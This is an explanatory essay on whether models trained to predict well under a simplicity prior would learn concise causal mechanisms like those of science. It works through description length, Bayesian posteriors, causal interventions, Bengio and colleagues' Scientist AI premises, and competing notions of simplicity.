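# Do learned models favour simple causal mechanisms like those of science?

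## Prediction, description length and causal mechanism

A machine-learning model is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure adjusts them until the program predicts a body of data well, such as the next words in texts or the shapes of proteins. Scientific theories also make predictions, but usually through a short account of what causes what. Some AI researchers hold that a system that predicts well and prefers short descriptions will settle on concise causal mechanisms much like those of human science. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) relies on this argument in its plan for a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it.

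### Likelihood as a number of bits

Suppose a model forecasts the weather each evening. On Monday it gives rain a probability of 0.8, and it rains. On Tuesday it gives rain a probability of 0.5, and the day stays dry. The model gave this pair of outcomes a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. This is its likelihood, the probability that a hypothesis or model gives to the observed data. Maximum likelihood training adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps to increase this number. The same applies to a language model, where the likelihood of a text is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each word, given the words before it.

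Products of thousands of probabilities are too small to work with easily, so practitioners take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and reverse the sign. The result is the log loss, which is lower when the likelihood is higher. With logarithms to base 2, an outcome that the model gave a probability of 1/2 adds 1 to the loss, one given 1/4 adds 2, and one given 1/1024 adds 10.

These units are bits in the literal sense. If a sender and a receiver share a model, they can agree on a code with short codewords for the outcomes the model makes probable and long ones for the rest. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, states the rule for the natural choice of code: the data D, encoded with the help of a hypothesis H, take up

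L(D | H) = −log₂ P(D | H) bits.

He illustrates the link between regularity and compression with strings of 10,000 binary digits. One repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. Another comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it. A string with about four times as many 0s as 1s, but no other pattern, falls in between. Encoding it with a model that gives each 0 a probability of 0.8 takes 0.32 bits for every 0 and 2.32 for every 1, or about 7,220 bits for the whole string instead of 10,000. On this reckoning, predicting better is the same as compressing further.

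### Bayes' rule and the two-part description

High likelihood is not enough to single out a good hypothesis. Through any n points on a graph one can draw a polynomial of degree n − 1 that hits every one of them, and it will usually do badly on the next points from the same source, because it has followed the noise. Statisticians call this overfitting. Bayes' rule brings in a second consideration:

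P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D).

Here P(H) is the prior, the weight a hypothesis has before the data come in, and P(H | D) is the posterior, its weight afterwards. P(D) is the same for all hypotheses, so it does not affect their ranking.

The prior that matters for the present argument is a simplicity prior. Write each hypothesis down in some fixed language (the choice of language makes a difference), count the bits, and call the count L(H). Then let the prior weight be proportional to 2 to the power −L(H), so that each extra bit halves it. If one now takes the negative logarithm of both sides of Bayes' rule, the multiplication becomes an addition:

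−log₂ P(H | D) = L(H) + L(D | H) + a constant.

The hypothesis with the highest posterior probability is therefore the one that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and then the data given the hypothesis. Grünwald presents the same sum as the "two-part code", the earliest version of the minimum description length principle. Because the sum includes the length of the hypothesis, it favours the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the data equally well, in line with Occam's razor.

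A hypothesis that lists all 10,000 digits of the uneven string makes the data certain, so L(D | H) is zero, but the list itself takes about 10,000 bits. The fair-coin hypothesis is very short but leaves 10,000 bits of data to encode. Stating the share of 0s to two decimal places adds about 7 bits to the hypothesis and saves about 2,780 bits in encoding the data. With only ten digits, the same 7 bits would save fewer than 3, and the fair-coin hypothesis would give the smaller sum. The penalty for length stays fixed while the saving grows with the data, so a simplicity prior has most influence where data are scarce or where several hypotheses fit them equally well.

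A full Bayesian calculation averages the predictions of all hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities, instead of using only the most probable one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives a case where this matters. Two explanations fit the evidence equally well, but only one implies that a certain action would do harm. The average keeps a substantial probability of harm, while maximum-likelihood training does not penalise a model that assigns all its probability to the harmless explanation.

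### Causal models and interventions

This arithmetic does not involve causes. In *From Probability to Consilience*, Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020) reconstruct the ordinary virtues of explanations from Bayes' rule, and they require only that an explanation supply a probability distribution over events. A table of frequencies can do that, but a causal hypothesis contains more than such a distribution.

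A simple example has three yes-or-no variables: whether it rained in the night, whether the sprinkler ran, and whether the grass is wet in the morning. It rains on 30 nights in 100. The gardener leaves the sprinkler off on rainy nights and tosses a coin to decide whether to run it on dry ones. The grass is wet if it rained or the sprinkler ran. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a causal model as one that gives every variable a finite set of direct causes, some independent random noise, and a function that computes the variable from its causes and noise. That function is the variable's mechanism. For the wet grass, the direct causes are rain and sprinkler, and the mechanism is a plain "or". For the sprinkler, the direct cause is rain and the noise is the gardener's coin.

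With these rules we can answer two kinds of question that sound alike: how probable rain is if we observe a variable's value, and how probable it is if we set that value ourselves. Of 100 mornings, 65 are wet, and 30 of those followed rain, so seeing wet grass raises the probability of rain from 0.30 to 0.46. Now suppose a neighbour soaks the lawn with a hose every morning, whatever the weather. This is an intervention: it sets a variable from outside, so its usual causes no longer determine it. In the model, we replace the mechanism for wet grass with the value "wet" and leave the other mechanisms unchanged. The probability of rain stays at 0.30, because hosing the lawn does not cause rain. The difference is larger for the sprinkler, since finding it running means the night was dry, while switching it on ourselves leaves the probability of rain at 0.30.

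A table of how often each combination of rain, sprinkler and wet grass occurs would fit any diary of such mornings exactly as well as the causal model, with the same log loss, but it has no entry for wetting the grass with a hose. Much of the difficulty in the claim about learned models comes from this gap, because training on observations rewards only what the table and the causal model have in common.

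In the lawn example, predicting wet grass from rain takes a single step, but inferring rain from wet grass requires adding up all the other ways grass gets wet. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses the same example to point out that the number of alternatives grows exponentially in realistic cases. Even when a causal model is short, reasoning with it to answer ordinary questions can therefore take a very large computation.

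### What philosophers have taken explanation to be

Philosophers of science mostly agree that a statement can be true and well supported without explaining anything, but they disagree about what more an explanation needs. A bird guide, for example, describes a species without explaining why it looks or behaves as it does.

Carl Hempel held that an explanation is a valid deduction from true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature that the deduction needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of deducing Mars's future position from Newton's laws and the masses, present positions and velocities of Mars and the Sun. On Hempel's account, explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected, so explanation is very close to prediction. Hempel never found a satisfactory way to distinguish laws from accidental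 truths, such as his example that all members of a certain school board in 1964 were bald.

Philip Kitcher held that science explains by unification, deriving descriptions of many phenomena from a few strict patterns of argument that it reuses. This account comes closest to description length, since deriving many conclusions from few patterns is a kind of compression. Kitcher also hoped to recover causation from unification. Barnes objected in 1992, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that in Newtonian mechanics one can derive the planets' present motions from their future ones as economically as their future motions from their present ones. The two derivations unify equally well, but people ordinarily take only the forward one to cite causes.

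According to James Woodward, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability, and an explanation has to show how E would have differed if things had been different. A man's birth-control pills do not explain why he fails to become pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them either. Generalisations also differ in the range of changes under which they hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) compares Hooke's law, which fails when a spring is stretched too far, with the inverse-square law of gravity, which holds over a wide range of changes to the masses and the distance but fails where the effects of general relativity become important.

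Machamer, Darden and Craver started from the life sciences, where strict laws are rare. In their account, explaining a phenomenon means showing how organised parts produce it through their activities. For example, a nerve impulse is explained by describing the cell membrane, its ion channels and the steps in which these open and close. A randomised trial may establish that a drug causes recovery and still leave this sort of mechanism unknown. In causal modelling, "mechanism" has a less demanding sense, in which the rule relating the sprinkler to wet grass counts as a mechanism whether or not anyone can trace the water's path. The claim that learned models favour simple causal mechanisms requires only this second sense.

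### A table, Kepler and Newton

A method can predict the motion of the planets without describing it briefly or identifying its cause. An astronomer with a long enough table of past positions can forecast where Mars will be next month by finding an earlier stretch of its motion that resembles the present one and reading off what came next. The forecasts may be good, but the table gets longer with every night of observations and every planet added.

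Under Kepler's laws, each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and the square of the orbital period is proportional to the cube of half the ellipse's long axis (roughly the planet's average distance from the Sun). About six numbers per planet, along with some small corrections, can then replace thousands of rows of data, which makes the two-part description much shorter.

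Under Newton's law of gravitation, any two bodies attract each other with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Together with his laws of motion, it predicts that the planets follow nearly the ellipses Kepler described, with slight departures because they also pull on one another. For a few years of naked-eye observations, Kepler's and Newton's laws give nearly the same forecasts.

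Newton's theory answers more of Woodward's questions about what would happen if something changed than Kepler's laws do. If there were a new planet between Mars and Jupiter, Kepler's third law would give the length of its year from its distance, but only with Newton's law could one work out how far it would pull Mars off its ellipse. Newton's theory also covers a change in the Sun's mass. In Kepler's laws, the ratio of distance cubed to period squared is just a measured constant, but in Newton's theory it depends on the Sun's mass. An orbit of the Earth's size around a Sun twice as heavy would therefore take about 258 days instead of 365.

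Grünwald gives the example of a table of heights and the times an object takes to fall from them. One compresses it by writing down the coefficients of a second-degree polynomial, then the heights, then the small deviations of the measured times. The polynomial is short and predicts very well for any drop near the Earth's surface where air resistance is slight, but it does not give the mechanism. The formula alone is closer to Kepler than to Newton, since one cannot work out the coefficient's value on the Moon without a theory of what determines it.

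### Two forms of the question

A learned model built to approximate the posterior under a simplicity prior favours short hypotheses by construction. In Bengio and colleagues' version, the hypotheses are also causal by construction, because the prior ranges over causal models. It remains uncertain whether the causal models that gain weight would be correct and resemble those of science, and how closely a real system could approximate the posterior, which nobody can compute exactly for hypotheses about the world at large. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, researchers had by then tried the relevant methods only on theories from narrow domains, which were short enough for networks far smaller than those of the leading AI systems.

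The claim can also be about the networks that companies and laboratories already train. Their basic objective is log loss or something similar, usually with no explicit penalty for the length of a hypothesis and no requirement that it be causal. If these networks still favour simple mechanisms, the cause must be the data or implicit bias, which is the tendency of an architecture and its training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Accurate prediction alone does not show that a network has learned a simple mechanism. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, notes that deep networks often predict accurately without the explicit symbolic theories that science has traditionally favoured. His most prominent example is AlphaFold 2, whose database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Experiments are needed to determine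 whether the parameters of such a network contain anything that should be called a mechanism.

Evidence about one form of the claim does not automatically apply to the other. A theorem about the posterior does not establish what training does to an actual network, and a network that has learned a shortcut (a pattern that holds in the training data but does not cause the outcome) does not refute the theorem. The two forms are still connected, because the Scientist AI would use neural networks to approximate the posterior, and those networks would have their own implicit bias.

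## The argument from simplicity and prediction to causal explanation

The Scientist AI proposal makes the claim about systems built to approximate a posterior. The reasoning is spread over several sections of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and it comes down to four premises:

1. Training brings the system close to the Bayesian posterior over theories, given its data.
2. The prior in that posterior gives shorter theories more weight.
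3. The shortest descriptions of large and varied data consist of causal mechanisms, each of which serves in many contexts.
4. Mechanisms of this kind resemble those of human science.

If all four premises hold, the system will explain its data by concise causal mechanisms that a scientist could read and check. Premises 1 and 2 describe how engineers would build and train the system. Premises 3 and 4 also depend on what the world and its data are like, so good engineering alone cannot make them true.

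### Where the argument came from

Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, began by noting that neural networks often did well on data like their training data but badly when conditions changed. They compared E = mc², which should hold whatever else happens in the world, with an equation in which a country's output grows 5% a year, plus noise. The second equation may fit that country's records and still fail once circumstances change. They suggested separating stable knowledge (the mechanisms) from what varies (the values of the variables), and storing the stable part in small pieces that a system can recombine.

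Goyal and Bengio listed the inductive biases, or built-in preferences among solutions, that might achieve this: high-level variables should play causal roles, each rule should depend on few variables, and causal chains should be short. In 2020, they thought that researchers still had to add these biases to networks, and that more data and computing power would not be enough without them. They did not expect ordinary training to produce causal structure.

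Bengio introduced the posterior to this argument in *AI Scientists*, a blog post that preceded the Scientist AI papers. He imagined an AI system like a theoretical physicist who reads everything, including reports of other people's experiments, but never does any. The system would weigh theories by their posterior probability. Bengio wrote only that the theories "can be causal", and that it may be possible to constrain the system to express them in language people understand. He also noted that many causal theories are compatible with any dataset, even an infinite one, unless it includes experiments on every possible causal variable. This was his reason for keeping many theories instead of settling on one.

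*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* goes further and argues that the theories are likely to be interpretable, like those of human science, because of the preference for short theories that predict well.

### From training to a posterior

A language model learns from sample texts of the kind it should produce, but nobody has a collection of theories sampled in proportion to their posterior probability. We can, at least in principle, score any proposed theory by multiplying its prior by its likelihood, which gives a number proportional to its posterior probability.

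*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* therefore proposes methods such as generative flow networks, which train a neural network to produce each object with a frequency proportional to its score. If the training loss reached zero, the network would sample theories from the exact posterior. A second network learns to answer questions, largely from examples generated by the sampled theories, and its answers approximate an average over those theories. On this account, more computing power brings the answers closer to the correct probabilities, whereas the amount of available text limits a network that imitates text.

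Good theories are hard to find. The paper compares the task to a visually impaired person trying to find all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter. Mountains already found may suggest where to look next, but the person would have to visit every spot to be sure of finding them all. Similarly, the network may never propose the best theory, in which case it will give that theory too little weight, however short it is.

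The proposed partial remedy is to supply all existing human theories as candidates for the system to score. This should improve the system's accuracy, but it complicates premise 4, because if the favoured theories then look like those of human science, part of the reason may be that people supplied them.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) turn premise 1 into explicit conditions. They require a training objective whose only minimum is the posterior, and they assume that, with enough computing power, the predictions come close to the posterior on nearly all the questions users would ask. From this assumption they prove that answers given with confidence that the posterior does not support become rare. They leave to later work the question of how far a system with a given computing budget would fall short. Premise 1 is therefore a goal for engineers, and the proof shows what would follow if they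 reached it.

### Short descriptions and shared mechanisms

Premise 2 is a design decision. The designers adopt a simplicity prior and set no upper limit on the length of a theory. The 2025 paper does not settle which language to use when measuring that length in bits.

In the 2026 version, the prior has to be broad and neutral between causal models, and Bengio and colleagues give one based on description length as an example. Their formal definition requires only that every causal model start with a weight above zero. They also require at least one of the hypotheses to be a correct model. They argue that this is plausible because the hypotheses may use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a computer program can carry out any calculation that a step-by-step procedure can, so such hypotheses should be able to express every known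 scientific model. However, a correct model may still start with a very small weight.

The variables in their causal models are the truth values of statements, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". There are far too many variables to write down a mechanism for each, so a causal model is a program that takes a variable's name and returns its mechanism.

This format shows why brevity favours reuse. A program with a separate rule for rain on each date gets longer with every day it covers, but it stays the same length if it returns one rule for all dates, with the preceding weather as an input. For predictions about the future, however, Bengio and colleagues require this reuse rather than relying on brevity to produce it. They assume that causal laws do not change over time, so they require every future variable to have the same mechanism as some past variable.

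Brevity should also favour mechanisms with few direct causes. If we write a mechanism as a table, a yes-or-no variable with two yes-or-no causes (like the wet grass, with rain and sprinkler) needs 4 entries, and one with 20 such causes needs 1,048,576. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the prior would therefore push towards many small, specialised mechanisms. A theory could in principle include a whole neural network as a mechanism by listing the network's parameters, but the list would be so long that the system should do this only where no compact theory explains the data equally well.

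None of this shows that short causal descriptions of the world exist. As evidence that they do, the 2025 paper gives cases where the rules are short but their consequences are hard to work out. The nine rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing at the level of a strong human takes a comparatively large neural network. The equations of physics are also short, but calculating a molecule's properties exactly from them is intractable. In principle, a system could identify such rules from a modest number of well-chosen observations, then generate as many practice examples as its computing power allowed.

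Both cases are favourable to premise 3, because people devised the rules of Go and physics is the science best known for short laws. An economy or a living cell may have no description that short, and the premise requires one for each field in which the system is supposed to explain things.

### Why the theories might resemble human science

The case for premise 4 is that the system and human scientists would select theories by similar standards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that scientists often explain by "concise causal mechanisms", written in mathematics or ordinary language. The system would favour theories that are compact, predict well and do not take too much computation to use. The paper infers that the system would produce sparse causal models that use abstract concepts and keep separate causes apart, and that people could question it about any step in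 more and more detail.

The amount of computation a theory requires matters more here than the word "simplicity" suggests. To score a theory, a neural network with limited computation estimates how probable the theory makes the data. If the calculation is too demanding, the estimate will tend to be too low and the theory will receive less weight. The paper's example is quantum physics, which works for small systems but becomes unusable for large ones. Chemical theories are less general and less accurate, but the network can calculate with them, so they would score better for larger molecules. For still larger systems, concepts from biology would score better for the same reason.

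This gives a reason to expect something like the familiar division into sciences. Brevity alone would not, because adding chemistry to physics makes the whole description longer. Premise 2 is also incomplete, because the theories a system favours would depend on its available computing power as well as on their length. A system with much more computing power than any human scientist might keep using theories that people find unworkable.

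The designers require the system to state its theories in natural or formal language, so readers would recognise the words. But the words might not mean what readers take them to mean, and much of the 2026 paper's argument is about this problem.

### Facts and reports of facts

Most written data record what people said, and some of what they said is wrong. A system that learns to predict text may learn what people tend to say instead of what is true. To address this, the 2025 paper treats a statement X as an unobserved cause of the observed event "someone wrote X", alongside other causes such as the writer's intentions.

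Bengio and colleagues build the distinction into the data. Before training, a separate process turns every source into records of two kinds. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation, or a proven statement. A communication act records what a named source said, and when and where. Most ordinary sources become communication acts.

For example, one record may state that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The record is true because the society did make the claim. The claim itself becomes a latent variable, which should get a negligible probability because it does not fit most of the data.

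Outside mathematics and formal science, nearly all records would be communication acts, so the network would rarely receive "X is true" as an observation. So whenever a record reports that someone asserted X, Bengio and colleagues also require the system to include the truth of X among the latent variables with which it tries to explain the record.

That secures the variable a place in the explanation without ensuring that it explains anything. For the latter they rely on an assumption they call factual latent dominance: with enough data, the causal models with most posterior weight will typically give latent facts a central explanatory role, even if reports also appear as variables. They support it with three considerations:

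- People's beliefs generally come from the state of the world. Facts therefore lie upstream of reports, and a causal model that includes them should give the reports a higher likelihood than one that simply takes the reports as given.
- A single fact, such as a compound's having a certain property, can explain reports in many contexts. Without it, each context needs its own explanation.
- Facts constrain one another. Two people can make contradictory claims and both records will be true, but the claims cannot both be true, so settling one fact limits what the model can accept elsewhere.

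A variable labelled "the compound dissolves in water" could stand for something else inside the network. Bengio and colleagues expect "semantic anchoring" to prevent this. The same words name the latent fact and the content of the claims about it, so the simplest solution is to learn one representation for both. A variable with a hidden, different meaning would take extra bits to describe, which only better predictions could justify. It would also have to agree with paraphrases, translations, logical consequences and measurements from many sources, and they think a wrong interpretation would generally conflict with at least one of these.

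### Forty documents about a compound

An invented example, not taken from either paper, shows how far description length can support this. Of 40 documents on whether a certain compound dissolves in water, 38 say it does and 2 say it doesn't. If we treat each document as a separate fair coin toss, recording their claims takes 1 bit per document, or 40 bits in all.

Now add one latent variable, the fact of whether the compound dissolves, and suppose that each source reports the fact correctly with a probability of 0.95. Stating the fact takes 1 bit. Each correct report then costs −log₂ 0.95, or 0.074 bits, and each wrong one −log₂ 0.05, or 4.32 bits. The total is

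1 + 38 × 0.074 + 2 × 4.32 ≈ 12.5 bits.

This saves 27.5 bits, minus the bits needed to describe the mechanism. Stating the reliability to two decimal places takes about 7 bits, and stating the rule that sources usually report the truth takes some more.

With only one claim to explain, using the latent variable takes one bit more than stating that 95% of the documents assert the claim. Both descriptions need 7 bits for the percentage, but the latent variable needs another bit for whether the claim is true. It saves bits when the same percentage can be reused across claims. For 1,000 claims, a separate percentage for each would take about 7,000 bits. If the sources are equally reliable throughout, a single percentage serves all the claims, and each needs only 1 bit to mark it as true or false, for a total of about 1,007 bits.

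However, a different latent variable works just as well. Suppose the variable is the prevailing opinion about the compound, for or against, and each document follows that opinion with a probability of 0.95. Every number stays the same, including the total of 12.5 bits, and the mechanism is just as short. If the data consist only of these documents, description length cannot favour the fact over the opinion.

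Measurements can make a difference. Suppose the data also include 20 laboratory tests with the same reliability of 0.95, and the compound dissolves in 19 of them. The table gives the bits needed under four descriptions, excluding the mechanisms.

| Description | Latent variables | 40 documents | 20 tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No latent variable | 0 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Opinion behind the documents only | 1 | 11.5 | 20 | 32.5 |
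| Opinion behind the documents, and an unconnected fact behind the tests | 2 | 11.5 | 5.7 | 19.2 |
| One fact behind both documents and tests | 1 | 11.5 | 5.7 | 18.2 |

An opinion alone does badly because it doesn't explain the tests. But if we allow an opinion and an unconnected fact, the shared fact has an advantage of only 1 bit, which makes it twice as probable. If the pattern recurs over 1,000 such claims, the advantage grows to 1,000 bits, which is strong evidence.

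Opinion is sometimes wrong. If it matches the facts on 95% of 1,000 claims, a model in which facts shape opinion needs about 286 bits to record where the two differ, while recording every opinion separately takes 1,000. The connection still saves about 714 bits, minus the bits needed to describe it. The saving would be the same if opinion shaped the facts, so we cannot learn the direction of causation by counting bits in observations like these.

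The example tests premise 3 and assumes premises 1 and 2. It supports factual latent dominance for subjects where measurements, or other evidence independent of the reports, connect many claims with the world. In a subject that consists entirely of reports, the model will contain a variable called "X is true" because the design requires one, but that variable could stand for the prevailing opinion without making the model more complex. Links between reports may do less than one would hope to rule this out, since a model of what well-informed people believe would also be consistent across many contexts.

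Bengio and colleagues hold that a system with weakly anchored variables should express uncertainty or decline to answer. An exact posterior would do something similar here, because it would give equal weight to two readings with the same prior and likelihood. A network that only approximates the posterior might settle on one of them.

### What the authors claim and how they would test it

Bengio and colleagues describe factual latent dominance as one of their "empirical adequacy premises" and state that their framework does not prove it. They say the same of a companion assumption, that with enough data and computing the network will learn the intended meaning of the statements it has to judge. Their claims about accuracy also apply only in the limit of ample data and computation. The paper contains no experiments, and they ask anyone who builds such a system to test the assumptions where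 possible.

For factual latent dominance, they suggest examining the latent variables the system proposes when it explains its data. They would also ask it about the same claim as "X is true" and as "someone said X", and check whether the answers are consistent across contexts. For the companion assumption, they propose pairs of questions that differ only in which of these two forms they use. They would also check that answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, and that they are consistent with contradiction and entailment between claims. A further test would use factual questions in areas where the training data consisted mostly of communication acts.

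Some of these tests would not separate the two latent variables in the compound example, fact and prevailing opinion. Translation and paraphrase don't change prevailing opinion, so a system that had learned opinion and treated it as fact could pass those checks. A more informative test would use a false claim X that most documents assert but measurements elsewhere in the data contradict. A system that had learned the fact should answer that X is false, but still predict that most documents will assert it.

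The design calls for training a model from scratch. Bengio and colleagues add that fine-tuning an existing language model with their objective and their two kinds of record could still provide evidence of the method's advantages in safety and reasoning. Such an experiment would be less informative about premises 3 and 4. An existing language model has already learned from a great deal of human science, so any explanations it gave in the style of science could have come from its original training texts rather than from a preference for short descriptions.

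## What counts as simple

The simplicity prior in the Scientist AI proposal measures a theory by its length in bits, but the argument built on it also favours theories with few direct causes and theories that take little computation to use. Statisticians often use "simple" differently, for example to mean having few adjustable numbers or making narrow predictions. Which of two hypotheses is simpler can depend on which of these properties is used, and a proof about one property may not hold for another.

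### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string and then halts. For a universal computer U, one that can run any program given suitable code, Ruffini (2009), in *Reality as simplicity*, writes it as

K_U(x) = min l(p), over all programs p for which U(p) = x,

where l(p) is the length of the program. The first million binary digits of π look like coin tosses, but a short program computes them all, so their Kolmogorov complexity is far below a million bits.

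In 1964, Ray Solomonoff used program length to define a prior. Suppose we write a program by tossing a fair coin for every bit. Any particular program of l bits then comes up with a probability of 2^(−l), and the probability that the computer prints x is

P_U(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), summed over all programs p for which U(p) = x.

One program of 100 bits adds as much to this sum as 1,024 programs of 110 bits. According to Ruffini, the shortest program dominates the sum, so P_U(x) is roughly 2^(−K_U(x)). To predict the next digit, we compare the weight of the string so far followed by a 0 with its weight followed by a 1.

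No algorithm can compute these quantities for every string. To confirm that a program is the shortest, we would have to check every shorter one, but some of them run forever, and no general method can identify those. Ordinary file compression still gives an upper limit, because the compressed file and the decompression software together form a program that prints the data.

### Free parameters and the range of predictions

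Scientists often call a formula simple if it has few free parameters, which are the numbers they set from data. A straight line has two and a parabola has three. But the number of parameters doesn't measure how wide a range of data a formula can fit. The curve y = sin(ax) has only one parameter, yet we can choose a to make the curve positive or negative at suitably spaced points in any pattern we like.

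Bayesian statistics penalises a wide range of predictions directly. Suppose we toss a coin 20 times and compare two hypotheses. "Fair" gives every sequence of tosses a probability of 2^(−20), or 1 in 1,048,576. "Unknown bias" has a free parameter p, the chance of heads, and treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally probable beforehand. For a given p, a sequence with h heads has a probability of p^h (1 − p)^(20−h). Averaging this over all values of p gives

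P(D | unknown bias) = ∫₀¹ p^h (1 − p)^(20−h) dp = h! (20 − h)! / 21!

If 11 of the 20 tosses come up heads, the probability of the observed sequence under the unknown bias is 1 in 3,527,160, so the data favour the fair coin by about 3.4 to 1. If 15 come up heads, the probability is 1 in 325,584, and the data favour the unknown bias by about 3.2 to 1.

We get the same ratios if we use the number of heads instead of the sequence. With an unknown bias, each of the 21 possible totals has the same probability, 4.8%. With a fair coin, the probability is concentrated around 10 heads, so a total of 11 has a probability of 16.0% and a total of 15 only 1.5%.

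If we had picked the best value of p instead of averaging, the unknown bias could never have lost. For 11 heads the best value is 0.55, which makes the sequence 1.105 times as probable as a fair coin does. David MacKay, in a reply quoted in *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), gives the relation between the two calculations:

marginal likelihood = best-fit likelihood × Occam factor.

The marginal likelihood is the average we computed above. The Occam factor for 11 heads is 0.27, roughly the share of the range from 0 to 1 that remains plausible for p after the tosses. Multiplying 1.105 by 0.27 gives 0.30, or odds of 3.4 to 1 for the fair coin. With 15 heads, the best value of p, 0.75, fits 13.7 times as well as a fair coin, which outweighs the Occam factor of 0.24.

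This penalty doesn't require a simplicity prior. It appears even when we give both hypotheses the same weight beforehand, because the hypothesis with the unknown bias assigns most of its probability to outcomes that did not happen.

A third hypothesis, that p lies between 0.7 and 0.8, shows how this penalty can conflict with description length. It has one free parameter, so it is as simple as "unknown bias" by parameter count. It is less simple by description length, because we have to state the two limits, but simpler by the range of its predictions, which is narrower. A result of 15 heads would favour it over the fair coin by about 13 to 1.

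### Few causes and little computing time

A causal model can be simple because it has few causes or because it allows few outcomes. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) defines a measure of each, using models in which a variable's causes may allow it more than one value. A model has greater "structural simplicity" if fewer variables lie upstream of others, and greater "int-set simplicity" if it allows fewer outcomes across all possible interventions.

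In his example, Suzy and Billy both throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. In the full model, the bottle shatters if either rock hits it. If we remove Billy's rock as a cause, the bottle still shatters when Suzy's rock hits, but otherwise it may or may not shatter. The new model has a simpler structure, but it allows the bottle to survive a hit from Billy's rock or to shatter when neither rock hits, both of which the full model rules out. At the extreme, a model with no causal links lets every variable take any value, so no experiment could contradict it.

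Beckers writes that the two measures "pull in different directions". He rules out a model only if another model that also explains the data is simpler on one measure and at least as simple on the other. Among the models that remain, he treats those with fewer links as less normal.

In the lawn example from the first section, removing rain as a cause of wet grass shrinks the table for that mechanism from four entries to two. However, on the 65 mornings in 100 when the sprinkler has not run, the grass is wet on 30 and dry on 35, and the smaller model cannot predict which. Recording whether the grass is wet then takes about 1 bit for each of those mornings, or 65 bits for every 100 mornings in the diary. Description length counts both the size of the table and the bits needed to record the data, so with enough data it favours keeping rain as a cause.

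Solomonoff's prior does not depend on computing time, so a program gets the same weight whether it finishes in a second or in a billion years. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, which he describes in *The New AI*, is based on the fastest way of describing something instead of the shortest. It assumes that the total prior probability of everything that no method can compute within time t is at most inversely proportional to t. This makes near-optimal prediction computable, unlike prediction with Solomonoff's prior.

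Suppose a 100-bit program needs 2^60 steps to produce the data and a 110-bit program needs 2^20. If we weight programs by length alone, the shorter one gets 1,024 times the weight of the longer one. A simplified version of the speed prior also divides each weight by the number of steps, which gives the longer program 2^30 (about a billion) times the weight of the shorter one. The Scientist AI proposal would similarly favour less computation over a shorter description when it gives chemistry more weight than quantum physics for large molecules.

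### The invariance theorem

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the computer, or equivalently on the programming language, in which we measure length. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two universal computers U and A, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_A(x) + c.

The proof is that U can run any program written for A if we first give it a program that imitates A, and c is the length of that program. The same holds in the other direction, possibly with a different constant.

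If each imitation program takes 2,000 bits, the two complexities of a ten-million-digit string differ by at most 0.0002 bits per digit. But if two hypotheses take 300 and 350 bits in one language, a margin of 2,000 bits means we cannot tell which will be shorter in the other. Sterkenburg (2026) draws the same distinction in *Solomonoff induction*. The complexities per digit converge if we fix two machines and let the sequence grow, but the difference can be any size if we fix the sequence and choose the machines freely.

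In *The Relativity of Induction*, Muhlstein (2020) extends this to hypotheses. Given any finite data and any finite set of hypotheses that fit them, we can build a universal language that orders the hypotheses by length however we like, by taking an existing language and reassigning its shortest strings to the hypotheses we want to favour. He also argues that no language is simplest in itself, because each comes out simplest by its own measure, which counts the program needed to imitate any other language.

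These proofs choose the language after the hypotheses. A scientist might object that nobody would use such a contrived language, but calling it contrived means judging its simplicity, which we do in a language of our own.

### Grue and changes of coordinates

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this difficulty famous with an invented colour word. Call an emerald "grue" if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2030 and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the data equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds first examined in 2030 or later.

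"Grue" looks more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a date. If a colour word takes 10 bits and the clause about the date takes 30, then "green" takes 10 bits and "grue", which needs two colour words and the clause, takes 50. A simplicity prior then favours green by 2^40, or about a trillion to one. But people who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise, would need "green" defined as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen". In their language green takes 50 bits and grue takes 10, so the same prior favours grue by about a trillion to one.

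The invariance theorem holds here, with a constant of about 40 bits, but it does not help anyone choose between the two hypotheses before 2030, because until then every new emerald is equally likely under both. Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it to predict new cases far more often. This answer does not depend on the length of either word.

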